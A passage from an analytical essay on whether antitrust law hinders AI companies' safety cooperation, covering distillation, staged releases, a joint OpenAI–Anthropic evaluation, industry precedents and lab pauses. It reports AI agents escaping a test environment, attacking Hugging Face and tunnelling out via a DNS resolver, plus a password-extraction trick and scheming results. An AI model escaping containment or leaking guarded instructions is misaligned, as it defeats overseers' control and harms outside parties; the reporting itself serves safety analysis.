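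A narrower agreement would be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge. It might cover only accounts opened with false identities, require each company to check the evidence itself, and give customers a way to appeal. The companies could argue that antitrust law protects competition, not access by fraud. This is a good argument, and the national security interest would make the government less likely to sue. But a private plaintiff could still cite the dressmakers' case.

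The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the stolen data is worth less. A company can do this alone, but if several agreed on which customers should get worse answers, and how much worse, they would be jointly setting the quality of service for those customers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common method of distillation also has benign uses, so some of those customers would be innocent, and they might never find out that their answers had been altered.

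### Meserole's testimony and what followed

Meserole told a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that antitrust concerns had limited what the Forum's members discussed about distillation (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Answering Representative Vince Fong, he said that many different companies held the information needed to counter it. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to talking about how to identify distillation, and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

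He also gave rough estimates of the American lead in his testimony. Foreign models used to match the abilities of American ones after 12 to 18 months, he said, and now did so after 4 to 6. He thought distillation was partly responsible but did not say how much of the change it explained. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller shift in cyber abilities, with open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026.

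In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under export control law as well as antitrust law, and he added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The members of the organisation he runs would benefit from that guidance, so he had some reason to stress the legal obstacle. But he also told Congress that a body set up to share warnings had not discussed how to respond to a threat he considered serious.

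Two months earlier, on 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described the three companies as already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. This seems to contradict his account, but both can be true if the companies were exchanging some warning signs under close legal supervision and not addressing countermeasures.

The government was sending mixed signals at the time. According to Just Security, the administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. On 16 April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but that companies must not break the rules on "information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). His warning would not have reassured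 a company lawyer who had read about the Forum's work ten days earlier.

Cooperation on detection has grown since the hearing. On 30 September OpenAI disclosed the July campaign and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had shared information about the incident with the Forum and similar groups. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence. The three agencies' September advisory gives companies an official recommendation to cite when they compare data, but it doesn't change antitrust law.

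OpenAI described only countermeasures that it took itself. It banned accounts, tightened sign-up, monitored its networks more closely and fixed the bug. By November it had also made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Such leaks matter because, in OpenAI's tests, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries.

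One company can therefore do a great deal without talking to a rival, but it cannot fix the same weakness in a rival's model, and someone copying a model can still train on its ordinary answers. Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback for safety. O'Shei objects that customers who run AI agents need to read the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

### The staged releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

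Developers can also slow copying with a staged release, in which selected users get a new model before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI each did this in 2026 with a model that had strong hacking abilities.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April to a group of trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the June hearing, said the group included roughly 50 large companies. Another member, Seth Magaziner, said some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him they had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. At the US government's request, OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 first to a "small group of trusted partners", a phrase quoted by Just Security.

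Anthropic acted on its own judgement and OpenAI acted at the request of officials. As far as the public record shows, neither arrangement depended on a promise from the other company, and neither raised much concern under antitrust law. There would have been more concern if the companies had agreed on how long to hold the models back or which security firms would get early access.

The head start may also have been too short. Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told the hearing that developers had fixed only 6 per cent (about 90) of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos. A longer limited release would have given developers more time, but Anthropic could not control when a rival would sell something similar.

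Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have comparable new models. Alder limits its model to trusted partners for twelve weeks, but Birch puts its model on general sale after three. Copiers can then start collecting answers from Birch's model, and criminals can use it directly. Alder's partners therefore get three weeks instead of twelve to repair their systems before attackers have an equivalent tool. Alder gives up nine more weeks of sales for very little extra safety, so if it expects Birch to release early, it may well do the same.

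Both companies could wait twelve weeks if each knew that the other would. Just Security makes this point about distillation, since a copier may need access to only one of several comparable models. It also warns that the necessary coordination could resemble an output restraint. The problem is smaller when the early model is clearly weaker, because Alder's wait still protects the abilities that only its own model has.

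A company can also undercut its own caution. Anthropic released Fable, a more constrained model than Mythos, while it was still worried about what Mythos could do, and the government put both under export controls for 18 days. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that Moonshot nevertheless extracted a significant amount of data from Fable and used it to train its Kimi K3 model.

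## Evidence on how far the exclusions hold companies back

Claims that antitrust law stops AI companies from working together on safety are hard to test, because the best evidence would be a record of a joint project that never happened. Suppose a researcher at one company, Alder, proposes that it and another company, Birch, test each other's unreleased models. Managers at both companies approve, but Alder's lawyer stops the project. A memo giving her reasons would show that legal advice ended a real plan, but there would also need to be evidence that the project would otherwise have gone ahead. If Alder's chief executive had already decided that Birch must not see the model, the project would have ended even without the lawyer's advice.

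No AI company appears to have published a case like this. Such cases could still exist, because legal advice is confidential, courts rarely force companies to reveal it, and a researcher who expects a refusal may never ask. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the federal antitrust agencies that unclear law does most of its harm through collaborations that firms narrow, delay or abandon, and much less through those that enforcers later challenge. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because the public record would be just as empty if the companies had never wanted to cooperate.

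A second approach is to look for subjects on which legal fear and commercial rivalry would lead companies to behave differently. There are few, because antitrust law is strictest about launch dates, prices and customers, which rivals would mostly hide from each other anyway. Distillation is an exception. This kind of copying costs all the leading developers money, so they have a commercial interest in working together against it, while legal caution discourages them from doing so. Chris Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation is therefore probably the best evidence that the law holds companies back. It still falls short of the standard, because he did not describe a plan that somebody dropped, and companies also have commercial reasons to keep their traffic data private.

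### Requests for guidance and accounts from inside the companies

Anthropic has sought clearer antitrust rules since at least 2024, when it urged regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws" in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. Felstead quotes this submission and a later statement by Anthropic that clearer rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for government action for years, according to Just Security. These requests are good evidence that the companies consider the law unclear, but none of the quoted statements mentions a project that the law stopped, so they are weak evidence about its effects.

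The companies also have an interest in saying that the law binds them. An exemption would protect them from treble damages, and "our lawyers won't allow it" is a more comfortable explanation for not slowing down than "we would lose customers". Hanley and Rao consider the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. That seems too harsh for Anthropic's 2024 submission, in which the company asked officials to explain the law, not relax it, and they might have replied with a strict reading that it disliked. Amodei's later request for a waiver is more open to suspicion, but it also exposed Anthropic to legal risk. Stan reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* now cite the request against the company.

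The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted in 2024 that if officials gave no guidance or safe harbour, risk-averse in-house lawyers at the leading companies would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees" (quoted in Just Security).

Events since then partly contradict the prediction. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the existing guidelines, which left lawyers with less to rely on. Yet the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Lawyers presumably reviewed both arrangements carefully, though. The Institute was writing about ordinary employees, and it may still be right that a researcher at one laboratory cannot simply call her counterpart at another.

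The off-the-record accounts from staff who blame their in-house lawyers are the nearest thing to direct testimony about this kind of everyday contact, but outsiders don't know how many people gave them, which companies they worked for or what they had wanted to do. Employees also hear only the reason they are given, and a manager who doesn't want to help a competitor can let the legal department refuse for him. Just Security treats fear of antitrust law as a central cause but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. It adds that legal review may be an even greater barrier for start-ups, which have fewer people to spare for it.

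Many groups outside the AI industry share the companies' view. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that urged the agencies to issue guidance on AI security. Their support adds little to the evidence about causes, because groups like these mostly reason from the same few public examples and cannot see what companies' lawyers decide.

The safety bodies' written rules are also inconclusive. They show that hosts such as the Linux Foundation keep certain subjects out of meetings, but not that anyone would have reached a useful agreement on those subjects without the rules.

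### Cooperation that went ahead without new protection

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to coordinate on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI operate under the same law and hire from the same pool of lawyers, so their positions probably differ because they were talking about different things. Amodei wanted to discuss how fast to advance, which is among the riskiest subjects companies could raise, whereas Lehane spoke of safety matters in general. OpenAI also had an interest in saying that no waiver was needed, because it had been meeting its rivals for weeks and was unlikely to announce that it had needed permission first.

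Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, leans towards OpenAI's side. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he writes that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and that several existing legal routes offer them different degrees of protection.

Companies can make some commitments without coordinating. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to bring in embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A company can copy a rival's public commitment within hours, and antitrust law is a weak justification for not doing so.

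The largest project to go ahead was Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Singh describes a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that could use the model only to find and fix security flaws and would share sensitive information and best practices with one another. She warns that the arrangement may break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google, for instance, could secure its browser before smaller rivals had access to the model, and a court might see the consortium as a joint refusal to deal with the firms left out.

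Her concern about the exchanges among partners is reasonable, but her concern about access is weaker if Anthropic chose the partners itself, because a supplier can generally pick its customers. However a court would judge the project, the companies' lawyers did not stop it. Dozens of large companies, some of them direct competitors, accepted a legal risk because they badly wanted the result. The sharing of information about distillation that Bloomberg reported in April also suggests that legal risk does not always stop companies from cooperating.

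Legal caution therefore seems to discourage companies from working together, but not to prevent it. They go ahead despite it when the benefit to them is large and immediate, as it was when Mythos found flaws in their own software. They may not go ahead with a safety project whose benefits go mainly to the public.

### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. It is the most detailed public example of two rival laboratories working together directly on safety.

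OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface that Anthropic's customers use, and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also relaxed some of its models' safeguards, which could otherwise have blocked the tests. An ordinary customer account would not have allowed this, so the companies had to cooperate.

The tests fell into four groups:

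- Instruction hierarchy means the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions, with built-in rules first and the user's requests last. In one test, researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the easier version. On other prompts Opus 4 sometimes recognised the trick in its reasoning and then gave the password away regardless.
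- On jailbreaks, the Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- Hallucination means presenting false information as fact. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers.
- Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal that the user or developer would not approve of. Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least often. Letting a model reason at length before it answered did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on.

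Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong or in danger), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but it was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 did, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Every model that Anthropic tested except o3 showed some sycophancy, though none seemed seriously misaligned.

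The companies did learn something from testing each other's models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had tried OpenAI's models in unfamiliar situations, confirmed some of OpenAI's own findings and identified several areas for improvement, most of which OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI also found the tests fairly easy to run. It warned against close comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's.

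All of the models tested were already publicly available, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Fortune (2026) wrote that the laboratories had tested one another's models before release, but OpenAI's report contradicts this. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, a newer model that Anthropic had not tested.

### Why the tests covered only released models

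Felstead suggests that the companies kept to released models "potentially due to the fear" that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention, but he cites no source inside either company. ICLE then used the example in its comments to the agencies. It repeated his caution at first but, after giving a second example, concluded that legal uncertainty "narrows the scope of permissible cooperation" in both cases. ICLE was treating his guess as part of a pattern, without any new information about what the lawyers at OpenAI or Anthropic had advised.

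The legal explanation is partly reasonable. An unreleased model reveals roughly what its developer will sell next and how good it will be, and the test date gives a clue to the launch date, all of which is competitively sensitive. But the tests would not restrict output, since each company could still release its model whatever the other found. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies could limit the risk by keeping the results from their sales and product staff.

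Trade secrecy explains the limit at least as well as antitrust law does. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, weeks after the tests. To include it, OpenAI would have had to show its most important product of the year to a close competitor before the launch. Anthropic could have learned which tasks the model did well and adjusted its own plans. OpenAI would have had good reason to refuse this even without antitrust law.

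Trust between the companies was also limited. TechBriefly reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, citing a breach of its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. Even so, a company that suspects a rival of misusing a public model is unlikely to share a secret one with it. Relations between the companies' leaders were also poor. Fortune reports that Altman called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Amodei would not hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister.

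Both companies give government institutes and independent testers early access to unreleased models, but this does not help outsiders tell the two explanations apart. It fits the secrecy explanation because an independent tester has no product of its own to improve, and it fits the legal explanation equally well because a tester is not a competitor.

Project Glasswing is more informative. Anthropic gave Google access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, even though Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. So neither secrecy nor antitrust law makes it impossible to share an unreleased model with a rival. Google is an unusual rival because it is also a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It was also using the model to check its own software, not to test whether Mythos was safe. Still, the example suggests that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor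 Anthropic had a strong enough reason to go further. Secrecy looks like the larger obstacle, and legal caution probably adds to it. The evidence would be clearer if Congress protected such tests by law and the companies still declined to run them.

### Enforcement against AI safety bodies

No antitrust agency appears to have brought a case against an AI safety body as of early December 2026. The *Buist* lawsuit is private and names four companies but no safety body.

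However, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor that collaboration in AI was "certainly something that we monitor", though he would not specifically discuss the companies' cooperation against distillation. Deccan Chronicle reported in September that antitrust regulators were already signalling scepticism about an exemption for safety coordination.

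Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sees the greatest risks to competition among AI developers' suppliers, in chips, power and construction. He thinks competition among the developers looks healthy, and points to their almost weekly releases of new models. His view should reassure a safety body that writes tests, but it should worry one that wants to discuss release dates, because a joint delay would reduce the frequent releases he cites as proof of a healthy market.

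There may be no cases because enforcers don't object to what safety bodies do, which would mean the lawyers are too cautious, or because safety bodies avoid the subjects that would provoke a case. Other industries have longer records, and three of them show quite different effects of antitrust law on safety.

### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

In the early 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust, and local officials pressed the carmakers to act. The companies responded with what appeared to be responsible cooperation. They ran a joint programme through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and from 1955 they shared patents on pollution controls with one another free of charge.

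But in January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had agreed in 1953 not to compete on the equipment. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install new devices only on dates that all of them accepted. One device was a simple valve that returned unburned gases from the crankcase to the engine. The government alleged that the companies had agreed to delay it on cars sold outside California, and that they could have installed it sooner.

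Exhaust controls were the clearest example. In early 1964 the carmakers told California they could not fit them before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement to fit exhaust controls to the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could have their own systems ready for the 1966 models.

The companies settled in October 1969, without admitting anything, through a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides accept. It barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls, from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards without the regulators' permission. They also had to license the shared patents to others royalty-free.

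The arrangement delayed safety because it removed the reward for being first. If General Motors invented a better device, its rivals would receive the patent free and no company would install it until all were ready. General Motors therefore could not use it to win customers, and regulators could not point to its cleaner cars as proof that the others were stalling. Outside suppliers, who had no part in the agreement, were the ones who showed what was possible.

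Alder and Birch could do the same with their weapons filter. Sharing the code would help them both, but if they also agreed not to switch it on until it suited both, the slower company would set the date. They might then jointly tell a regulator that the filter wasn't ready. In this case, a rule against discussing introduction dates would bring the filter into use sooner. So evidence that antitrust law has prevented some cooperation doesn't by itself show that it has made anyone less safe.

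Enforcers can also investigate companies that cooperate to do more than the law requires. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they reached a deal with California on emission limits stricter than the federal government wanted. It closed the investigation in early 2020 without bringing a case.

### Cyber threats and the 2015 Act

Companies' reluctance to share information about cyberattacks is the closest parallel to the AI companies' complaint, and it is better documented. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some firms were reluctant to share such information with rivals because advisers had warned that this "may raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Just Security). The two agencies had nothing to gain by exaggerating the problem. No agency has made a comparable finding about AI safety.

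The agencies thought the advice was mistaken, and declared that antitrust law was not and should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Justice Department had already taken this position in October 2000, when it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. Nearly fourteen years later, lawyers elsewhere were still warning their clients about much the same kind of exchange. So companies can hold back for years from conduct that the enforcers consider lawful.

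The 2014 statement did not settle the antitrust question either, because it could not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. Under the Act, private companies do not violate federal antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what the law allowed, but it made the law far clearer.

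The Act removed companies' fear of sharing technical warnings but left the ban on commercial coordination in place. It does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". This list covers most of the subjects that AI safety bodies avoid today.

It is less certain how much more companies shared as a result. Banks had been exchanging threat information through an industry centre since 1999, long before either the statement or the Act. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the Act's legal protections were in force. That system carried information between companies and the government,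 so the figure does not measure what rivals told each other directly. But it suggests that cost, trust and the usefulness of the data matter as well as the law.

The comparison partly supports the AI companies' complaint. Fear of antitrust law probably discourages them from exchanging some technical warnings that they could lawfully exchange, and clearer rules would help. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that companies would share everything useful once that fear was gone. It also has little bearing on joint delays, where the lawyers' concern is well founded.

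### The closure of the advertisers' alliance

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) shows what a lawsuit can do to a small voluntary body. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association of large brands, set it up in 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch on Facebook. Advertisers did not want their brands to appear beside such material. GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content, including a category that should carry no advertising, and said each advertiser could still decide where to spend its money.

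This resembles an AI safety body that defines a dangerous capability and leaves the response to its members. Critics thought the members had gone further. In July 2024 the Republican majority of the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of organising boycotts of platforms and news outlets whose content GARM's leaders disliked. On 6 August, Elon Musk's social media company, X, sued the federation and several advertisers in a federal court in Texas, alleging that they had conspired through GARM to withhold billions of dollars in advertising after Musk bought the company in 2022.

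Two days later the federation told its members it was discontinuing GARM. It denied wrongdoing but said the allegations had drained its resources. GARM had only two full-time employees. No judge had ruled on anything, and the defendants had not yet had to answer the complaint.

X continued the lawsuit and added more advertisers as defendants, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell. In March 2026, about 19 months after GARM closed, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law is meant to prevent.

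The FTC had meanwhile taken up the same complaint. In June 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. An advertiser thinking of reviving GARM would have to consider that condition as well as the judge's ruling.

Of the three cases, GARM comes closest to meeting the standard of evidence, because a named body was doing identifiable work and stopped within days of a lawsuit. But GARM also faced pressures other than the law. The congressional investigation had already made it a political target, and some advertisers may have wanted to leave a public quarrel with Musk regardless of their lawyers' advice.

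The Frontier Model Forum would be harder to close in this way, since its six members include some of the world's richest companies. But those members would be defendants too, and each could decide that membership was no longer worth the trouble. The most likely plaintiff would be a firm that had lost business, such as an open-weight model developer that cloud companies had dropped after the Forum criticised its safeguards. Such a firm would have much weaker grounds to sue than X believed it had against GARM, because the Forum shares technical warnings and lets each member decide whom to serve.

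## Do the exclusions remove the coordination that matters most?

Some supporters of a change in the law think antitrust law itself, and not just over-cautious lawyers, keeps AI companies from slowing down together. They think this would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than anything else the companies could do jointly. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might do more for safety than anything else the companies could try, although it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to get them into antitrust trouble.

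The argument has four premises:

1. Competition makes companies shorten their safety work, and this raises the risk of a catastrophe.
2. The risk would fall if the leading companies held back together.
3. They cannot hold back together without talking to one another.
4. They would have to talk about the excluded subjects, so the exclusions stop them.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all four are true would be about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

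### Why competition might shorten safety work

The premises about competition and joint restraint go back at least to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI. The paper argues that testing takes time and money, and that each week of it lowers a company's chance of being first to market. If the first company earns more than the second, each has a reason to test less. A company that cuts its testing improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too, and the companies end up in roughly the order they started in but with more dangerous products.

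A price war has the same structure. Each company cuts its prices because the others do, and all of them earn less. But customers gain from a price war, which is why antitrust law protects it. When companies compete by cutting safety work, much of the harm can fall on people who never bought their products.

Askell and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that being first may not be worth much. A later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this often outweighs the advantage of an early start. Drug companies also race to market, yet they do not usually sell untested drugs. The reply is that regulation, lawsuits and wary buyers make an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker, and all three are weaker for AI companies. Customers cannot inspect a model's safety, and a large enough disaster would cost more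 than any company could pay.

The events of 2026 are consistent with the premise but do not prove it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, only weeks after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company under pressure would do that, but so would one satisfied with its safeguards. The July statement by employees is better evidence, because people who see the decisions from inside wrote that competitive pressure kept companies from slowing down alone. Investors add to the pressure. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

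Competition can also improve safety. The carmakers allegedly suppressed this kind of competition by agreeing that none of them would get ahead on pollution controls. The 2019 paper leaves room for it, counting companies as cooperating if each keeps its safety work above an acceptable level and letting any company do more. An agreement on a minimum could help where competition is pushing standards down, while an agreement on a maximum would make things worse.

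### A two-laboratory example

Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented laboratories, each have a new model ready and must decide whether to launch it now or wait. If both launch, each earns $5 billion. If both wait, each earns $4 billion. If only one launches, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion.

There is also a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would hurt both companies, whichever caused it. Each company that waits cuts that chance by 2 percentage points. The table shows each company's earnings minus the expected cost of a disaster, in billions of dollars.

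| What a laboratory does | Earnings | Chance of disaster | Result if a disaster costs it 50 | Result if a disaster costs it 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches, and so does its rival | 5 | 10% | 0 | 4 |
| Waits, and so does its rival | 4 | 6% | 1 | 3.4 |
| Launches while its rival waits | 8 | 8% | 4 | 7.2 |
| Waits while its rival launches | 1 | 8% | −3 | 0.2 |

If a disaster costs each laboratory $50 billion, the two face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both wait and 0 if both launch. But if Birch waits, Alder gets 4 by launching and only 1 by waiting. If Birch launches, Alder gets 0 by launching and loses 3 by waiting. Alder therefore launches whatever it expects Birch to do, Birch reasons the same way, and both get 0.

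If a disaster costs each laboratory only $10 billion, each gets $4 billion by launching together and $3.4 billion by waiting together. They would not agree to wait even if the law let them discuss it.

The break-even cost of a disaster is $25 billion, which lies between these figures. Waiting together costs each laboratory $1 billion in earnings and lowers the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points, so it pays when 4 per cent of the cost of a disaster exceeds $1 billion. The initial 10 per cent risk doesn't affect this, because the laboratories face it either way.

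A laboratory that waits on its own gives up $4 billion, whatever its rival does, and lowers the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points. Waiting is worth it if a disaster would cost the laboratory more than $200 billion (4 ÷ 0.02). Above this second threshold, each laboratory would wait without any agreement. A ban on agreeing to wait therefore changes the outcome only if each laboratory expects a disaster to cost it between $25 billion and $200 billion.

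These sums count only the two laboratories. Suppose buyers lose $6 billion in total when both models arrive late. If a disaster costs each laboratory $50 billion, waiting together gains the laboratories $2 billion between them, so the laboratories and buyers together are $4 billion worse off. The delay is worthwhile overall only if a disaster would cost everyone else more than $100 billion, because 4 per cent of that is $4 billion. If it would cost them $20 billion, the laboratories would still agree to a delay that did more harm than good.

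The two laboratories could also refuse a delay that the public needed. If a disaster would cost each laboratory $10 billion and strangers $1,000 billion, the delay would be worth $40 billion to strangers, far more than buyers and laboratories would lose, but neither laboratory would agree to it. A company's willingness to wait is therefore a poor guide to whether it should wait, and allowing companies to talk to each other would not change that.

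Nobody knows the real values of any of these numbers, including how much a delay of a few months would reduce the risk.

### Whether outsiders would catch up

A delay by the leading companies does little good if someone else soon releases a similar model. Meserole estimated in June that foreign models were only four to six months behind American ones. The gap may differ for a particular danger, such as help with weapons, and it may be wider counting models the leading companies have not released.

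Suppose the American leaders are 20 weeks ahead and pause for eight. If their followers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to 12 weeks. After a few such pauses, developers who had never joined the agreement would be ahead.

The reply is that followers progress more slowly without the leaders' work to draw on. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that a slower American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable algorithms to steal. Lawfare similarly notes that, in the past, a leader that sped up often sped up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If half of the followers' progress came from the leaders, the eight-week pause would shorten the leaders' lead by about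 four weeks, not eight.

Nobody seems to have measured how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying. The American security agencies' account of Moonshot training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable suggests that copying matters. But Chinese laboratories also do their own research, and they can keep copying models already on sale while the leading laboratories pause.

If the leading AI companies paused, they could delay a terrorist getting help from a capable model for roughly as long as their followers need to build one. A pause would also postpone the first system so advanced that its developer might lose control of it, but again only until a follower could build it. A private agreement among American companies would delay either danger by months.

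### Whether companies can slow down alone

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the companies don't need anyone's permission to slow down. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replacing product liability with an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

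His wording undermines his point a little. Two competitors who "agree" not to build a product are restricting output, which antitrust law forbids. He presumably meant that each company should decide for itself, which is lawful. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is similarly impatient with chief executives who call their technology a threat to humanity and then talk as though somebody else should prevent it.

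Liability could in principle do what Sacks wants. If courts made companies pay in full for any disaster they caused, the companies would count other people's losses as their own. In the example, though, a laboratory would wait alone only if it expected to owe more than $200 billion. Few companies could pay that, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company whose losses stop at bankruptcy has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. From 9 December 2026, new European rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not need to prove negligence. This should encourage companies to fix ordinary defects, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

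OpenAI has paused by itself twice, and these pauses are the best evidence for Sacks's view. The first began in late July, after thousands of its agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold, although smaller runs had continued.

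The new protections did not hold for long. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent got past them on 20 September. OpenAI had given the agent an information-search task without internet access, but the agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had closed the gap, and restarted them on 1 October.

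OpenAI lost about 25 days of at least some of its training in ten weeks, so a leading company can stop expensive work without a promise from its rivals. But OpenAI was repairing its own systems after an embarrassing failure, and it had strong reasons to do that whatever anyone else did, including the risk of further attacks on outsiders, for which it could be sued. Its position was like that of the laboratory in the example that expects a disaster to cost it more than $200 billion. The stoppage isn't evidence that a company would wait a year for research that mostly protects strangers.

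OpenAI's products also stayed on sale during the pauses, and Astra came out between them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both limiting or slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping." In future, pausing alone may also set a company back further. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents now do over three days' worth of research for each day its human staff put in, so switching off such agents for a week would set a company back about three weeks of research at the human pace, in addition to any time its people lost.

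### Whether talking would be enough

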